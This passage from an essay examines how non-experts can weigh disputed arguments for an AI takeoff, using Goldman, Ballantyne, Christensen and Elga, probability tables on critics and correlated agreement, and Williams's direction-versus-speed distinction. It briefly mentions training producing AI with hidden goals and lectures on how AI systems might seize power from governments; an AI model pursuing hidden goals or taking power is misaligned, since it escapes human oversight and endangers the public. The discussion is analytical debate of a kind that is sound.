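After Krueger's comment, someone on the forum asked when a lack of knowledgeable critics should count as substantial evidence for a position. Another person answered that it depends on how many people know and care about the claim. The lack of good objections to 2 + 2 = 4 is strong evidence for it, because so many people use the sum that someone would have noticed a problem. But an obscure claim could have a serious flaw that nobody has spotted or bothered to write up.

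A calculation shows how much the number of readers matters. Suppose an argument has a real flaw, and each qualified reader independently has a 0.5% chance of finding and publishing it. The chance that *n* readers all miss it is 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column assumes a 50% prior chance that the argument is flawed, and that nobody would publish a convincing objection to a sound one.

| Qualified readers | Chance that all of them miss a real flaw | Chance that the argument is flawed, if no good critic appears |
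|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 47% |
| 100 | 61% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Silence is almost worthless as evidence if an argument has had 20 readers, but nearly conclusive if it has had 1,000. In 2018 Garfinkel estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety or governance with the very long run in mind. Others had certainly read the arguments, but many machine-learning researchers had seen only summaries. The silence Krueger noticed was therefore probably closer to the 20-reader case than to the 1,000-reader case.

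Many more people have read the arguments since then, but they are not independent of one another. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that dominate AI safety as a small world in which, for example, Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra are married. Suppose the arguments have a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and any flaw has a 50% chance of lying in an assumption that all 1,000 readers share and never question. The readers would then miss a flaw about half the time, so their finding none would lower the chance of one only from 50% to about 33%.

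Someone also has to judge which objections are good. If specialists recognise only one in five of the real flaws that critics point out, each reader's chance of producing a recognised objection falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and 1,000 independent readers would produce none 37% of the time. Some supporters of the Singularity Institute made this kind of judgement when they called doubts like Karnofsky's a layman's misunderstandings, but the institute's director later found merit in his complaints.

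Some arguments also attract few refutations because they are too vague to refute. Karnofsky did not claim to have disproved the institute's case, and wrote that its arguments were "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible". Premise 3 had a similar weakness before anyone tried to measure the feedback loop. The argument simply assumed that the loop was strong enough, so a reader might have found no mistake in it even though nobody had shown that it was true.

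Krueger instead attributed the shortage to critics becoming convinced once they engage with the arguments. The case for danger consists of many separate arguments, and only one has to succeed. But such a case would convince people even if every argument were bad. If five unsound arguments each independently convinced 20% of readers, about 67% of readers would accept at least one (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). Karnofsky's change of mind is therefore some evidence for the danger, but a list of converts is no substitute for examining the argument that convinced each of them.

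A case built on many arguments also discourages critics, because refuting one argument changes few people's minds. Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays as interested in a cause while its reasons change. Krueger accepted that this was happening to some extent. MIRI's position increasingly relied on newer ideas, such as the possibility that training creates a system with its own hidden goals. Such a change can reflect learning or motivated thinking. One way to tell which is to check whether people became less confident after the old reasons weakened and before they found new ones.

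### Who has a reason to write criticism

A careful refutation of AI takeoff arguments is a poor use of time for most machine-learning researchers, because they already think the conclusion is wrong and few of their colleagues care about the result. Garfinkel noticed that doubters from other fields worry about sounding ignorant if they object, and are not interested enough to become experts.

People who offer criticism may get little in return. A machine-learning engineer at Netflix with a doctorate in semiconductors and a forecasting prize offered to help with a sceptical assessment of AI safety research. The first person to reply described what a serious critic should be like, and above all wanted someone who expected to defend or revise the criticism over the long term. Another commenter, who sometimes wrote sceptical pieces, complained that it was hard to get anyone to criticise those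 pieces.

Insiders have salaries that pay for the reading and an audience that understands the details. They can also expect to have more influence. Garfinkel argued that examining the case for working on AI could be unusually valuable because the answer would affect how effective altruists spent their money for years. His talk attracted attention, and 80,000 Hours, which had long recommended careers in AI safety, interviewed him for more than two and a half hours in response. Effective altruists therefore rewarded at least one critic, but he had also told them that AI safety was among the most promising fields to work in. Someone who wanted to close the field down might have been less welcome, and an insider who reached that conclusion would also lose a reason for their own job to exist.

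Karnofsky's position in 2012 avoided most of these problems. GiveWell paid him to assess charities, the institute wanted GiveWell's approval, and he lost nothing by withholding it. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, which gave the institute a good reason to write one. Few outsiders have had both the time to study the argument and something specialists wanted.

Insiders now also have better access to evidence. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to prepare their report, and that Anthropic plans to give six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Outsiders have only the redacted report, which one sceptic said "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

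## How a non-expert can tell whose judgement to trust

Few people can check the evidence about AI research for themselves. Everyone else has to decide which of the people who disagree about a takeoff to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

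- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of them, including any qualifications they hold
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments, qualifications and track records

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it and exoteric if anyone can. Most of the important premises about a takeoff are esoteric. For example, a novice can't tell whether AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year. But a novice can watch a debate and notice that one expert answers every point and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater knowledge, and warns that quick, polished answers may only show practice at debating.

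A non-expert who sides with whoever replied last in a dispute about AI takeoff will change sides every few weeks, because each side nearly always has a reply. In 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because he thought such debates were a poor way to find the truth, and set out his objections in an open letter. One objection was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also cited a spoof paper arguing that machines can never be larger than people, since everything is big in some ways and small in others. Pinker continued the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on intelligence, rationality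 and the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

Qualifications are more useful in settled fields, where a degree shows that someone has mastered methods that work. No university can certify people in forecasting takeoffs, because nobody knows which methods work. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, which is a different subject from forecasting. When Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that the press assumed the people making the technology must know best. They probably do know best how it works, but that knowledge is of limited help in judging what it would do to a government or an economy.

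Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only experts can assess it now, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and check. A novice who sees astronomers get many such predictions right can trust them without learning astronomy. Alexander applies this test to Pinker, who guessed in 2022 that larger models would not overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum easily. The scored forecasts of AI progress are the same kind of evidence.

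Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeoffs, because none has happened. A prediction that one will happen by a certain date can be proved wrong, but a prediction that one will never happen can't be proved right, because it might still come later. If a fast takeoff does happen, non-experts may learn whom they should have trusted too late to act on it. The best substitute is a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, although in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on those questions was almost unrelated to forecasters' estimates of long-run risk.

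*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices who try to assess experts' reliability will consistently end up with better-justified opinions. That is probably right about whether a takeoff is coming, but it seems too pessimistic about narrower questions that can be tested by forecasts with dates attached.

### Experts outside their own fields

Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, which medical studies did not support. Ballantyne holds that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Experts can easily trespass by accident on "hybridized" questions, which take evidence or skills from several fields to answer. One example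 is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, because geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all have relevant evidence.

The takeoff argument is hybridized at almost every step:

| Premise | Questions it raises | Fields with relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There will be AI before long | Can machines do whatever brains do? How fast are they improving? | Philosophy of mind, neuroscience, machine learning |
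| 2. AI+ will follow soon after | Can people extend the method that produced AI? | Machine learning |
| 3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+ | How much does better AI speed up research? Do ideas get harder to find? How quickly can companies build chip factories? | Machine learning, economics, chip engineering |
| 5. AI++ will probably do grave harm unless people control it | What goals does training produce? Could machines take power from governments? | Machine learning, computer security, political science, military history |

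Only premise 2 nearly belongs to a single field. On premise 3, Thorstad was a philosopher working outside his field, but he could correct Bostrom's history of computer chips because he had the economists' evidence.

AI specialists also make claims outside their field. Chollet, an AI engineer, overlooked economic growth when he denied that complex systems grow exponentially. Christiano devotes one of his 2026 lectures to how AI systems might seize power, including the advantages he expects them to have in politics, persuasion and weapons. He led safety at the US government's main AI agency for two years, so he knows something about government. But he can't learn from his research on training AI systems whether soldiers would obey a machine.

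History may be the most neglected of these fields. Fisher and Severini show that people on both sides have treated the history of technology as curve fitting. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth in coal production and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of the singularity, prefers S-shaped curves, which flatten out. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but internet use in the United States has reached about 92% and is still rising. Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate needs a wider idea of expertise.

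Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no relevant evidence.
- The trespasser's own evidence is conclusive.
- The trespasser's skills carry over.

He thinks each is rarely justified. Skills do sometimes carry over when two problems have the same underlying structure. In a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the depth changed. But when researchers asked schoolchildren the age of a ship's captain who had 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that he only had to add. An engineer who turns a curve of test scores into a forecast of economic growth may be making a similar mistake, and so may an economist who applies the history of drug research to artificial researchers that a company can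 copy.

Ballantyne advises experts to learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or keep their confident claims narrow. An expert can also make a claim conditional on what another field finds, much as Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise. The economist Daron Acemoglu kept his claims narrow by estimating AI's economic effects over no more than ten years.

Noah Smith objects to Ballantyne in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This question is awkward for takeoff specialists because their field grew up around one argument. If they set those boundaries, almost everyone who found the argument unconvincing would be a trespasser. The philosopher Dan Williams tells Mounk in an interview, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that AI affects too many parts of society at once to suit narrow specialists.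 He compares the present to the early Industrial Revolution, a great age for polymaths, but adds that nobody can be very confident about how AI will turn out.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley sensibly argue that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit, but must also know whom to defer to, and how. By that standard, an outside sceptic should take the specialists' best replies seriously, and a specialist who predicts explosive growth should take growth economists' best replies just as seriously.

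### When equally good judges disagree

Sometimes none of these tests favours either side. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past they have been right equally often. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general version of this, the equal weight view. On this view, before you heard your friend's answer, you would have said that if you disagreed, you were no more likely to be right than your friend. The disagreement alone gives you no reason to change that opinion.

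It is not obvious where the middle lies between sceptical and concerned forecasts of AI risk. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's second study, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which the institute used to combine forecasts of a crux, gives about 1.7%.

Thomas Kelly disagrees with the equal weight view. In 2005 he argued that if one peer has judged the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first needn't revise their view, because the disagreement doesn't change what the original evidence supports. He later gave some weight to the other peer's opinion as well. Kelly's view is fair to people who have reasoned well, but it offers little help to a novice, who can't tell which peer has done so.

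Christensen also allows an exception. If your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can reasonably dismiss the answer. Many sceptics feel they can dismiss a takeoff in the same way, and many believers feel they can dismiss a risk estimate of one in a thousand. But the absurdity is easy to demonstrate at the restaurant because both friends know the total, and nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

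Elga's own exception fits the AI dispute better. People who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each thinks the other has a poor record on the whole subject and isn't a peer. The institute's two groups also disagreed about economic growth, how quickly society changes and how difficult AI is to control. This may explain why they could listen carefully to each other without feeling obliged to compromise. They are more likely to regain respect for each other's judgement through related questions that events can settle.

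### Why agreement can count for little

When many people agree, it matters how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman shows why with likelihood ratios. If experts X and Y both accept a claim, the ratio for the pair is:

(chance that X accepts it if true ÷ chance that X accepts it if false) × (chance that Y then agrees if true ÷ chance that Y then agrees if false)

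If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for the claim, even if Y sometimes disagrees with X.

Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of accepting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false, a ratio of 2. The table shows how much the effect of nine more opinions depends on where they come from. The middle row assumes each person checks the claim separately.

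| How nine more experts came to agree | Chance that each agrees (if true / if false) | Likelihood ratio for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| They studied the question independently | 80% / 40% | 1,024 |
| They heard the first expert's view and checked it a little | 90% / 80% | 5.8 |
| They heard the first expert's view and usually adopted it | 90% / 90% | 2 |

Much of the alarm in November 2026 came from one source, METR's report on Anthropic. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project moved its forecast forward by five months and called METR's findings its biggest new piece of evidence. Christiano also cited the report. Both can examine it critically, so their agreement adds something, but they are closer to the middle row than the top one. People also learn from those around them. Smith writes on Noahpinion that almost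 every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about an intelligence explosion.

Sceptics share sources too. Many cite the same economists' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Fisher and Severini give its main figure, which is that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If ten sceptics repeat that figure, they have still provided only one measurement.

### Who joins the field, and who pays them

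A head count is also misleading when people's opinions affect who gets counted. Suppose 1,000 people study the takeoff argument and 200 find it convincing. If one in five of those 200 goes to work on AI risk, but only one in 50 of the others does, the field gains 40 believers and 16 sceptics. About 71% of its members then believe the argument, although 80% of the people who studied it were unconvinced. If the argument had convinced 500 people instead, the figure would be 91%. In both cases, a novice would find that most specialists believe in a takeoff.

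Unconvinced members may also find the field uncomfortable. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares going to a conference on advanced AI as a sceptic to attending a service of someone else's religion. Believers there made him feel that his doubts came from a lack of imagination, knowledge or even empathy. He describes them as friendly, well-meaning professionals, not frauds. Still, someone with his views might stop attending, and then no one would count him as a specialist.

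Surveys of experts can over-represent people who already believe the argument. Bostrom based his dates for human-level AI in *Superintelligence* on such surveys. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, and that people who care about advanced AI are more likely to answer questions about it. Universities may have the opposite bias if strong believers leave for AI companies, as some company researchers told Field, Douglas and Krueger. The most useful opinions therefore come from people who studied the argument for some reason other than believing it, such as Karnofsky, who was assessing a charity, and most of the researchers Gates interviewed.

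Goldman's other reason for discounting an opinion is money. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. It is hard to find an equivalent of those nonprofits in AI, because safety charities need donors who think the danger is serious, and a professor who has spent years calling AI overhyped would lose face by changing position. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funds, which a novice can hardly detect by asking its members.

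A company's warnings about its own product are hard to interpret. A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as it normally would if a car maker told customers that its cars might kill them. But investors may take a warning about powerful AI as a sign that it will be valuable. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at 17% above the offer price, two weeks after METR's report. The warnings plainly didn't scare investors away, though this doesn't show that they raised the price. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because giving up a job is a sacrifice, but sincere people can still be wrong.

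### Williams on direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) suggests what someone might reasonably believe without settling the whole dispute. He describes three predictions that many people in AI safety share: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at almost every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about the direction of change with claims about its speed and scale.

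Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, doesn't confidently predict that progress is about to stop, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. They can still expect self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and social change to be more gradual.

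He knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism, so he says sceptics must admit that the "crazy AI people" might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. The best sceptical arguments, including those of Thorstad, Naam and most of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, also leave the predicted direction unchallenged.

Distinguishing the direction of AI progress from its speed is useful to a novice because direction is easier to check. Anyone can see that AI systems now prove theorems and write software that they couldn't a few years ago. Estimates of speed depend on disputed measurements by a few specialists.

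But it is easy to be right about the direction of change. Henry Adams was right that technology would go on advancing, but that was little help to anyone who planned for it to reach infinity in 2025. Governments that could adapt to superhuman AI over fifty years might fail completely if they had two. The strength of an effect can also change the kind of outcome it produces. "AI will speed up AI research" is correct whether or not the feedback loop is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

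Some of the people Williams counts as responsible sceptics do not fully fit his description. He includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, but according to the AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", which is a dispute about direction. Williams also includes Pinker, whose 2022 guess about larger models is the kind of prediction he thinks responsible sceptics should avoid.

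Other critics would say that Williams concedes too much. Salvaggio called the evidence that AI is heading towards general intelligence "flimsy", and wants policymakers to concentrate on the likeliest harms, such as biased automated decisions. Prospect's article argues that the main problem is how the industry has framed the debate, rather than whose probabilities are right. Since Salvaggio wrote in October 2025, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer has checked the proof, so it is now much harder to deny that AI is heading that way. His advice doesn't depend on denying it, because a government can accept that AI will become very powerful and still spend most of its effort on harms that are already happening.

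Believers object that sceptics have no good reason to expect a slowdown at any particular point. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that this will happen just before AI reaches human ability. He is right that diminishing returns don't show where progress will stop, but past progress also doesn't show how far AI will surpass human ability, or how soon.
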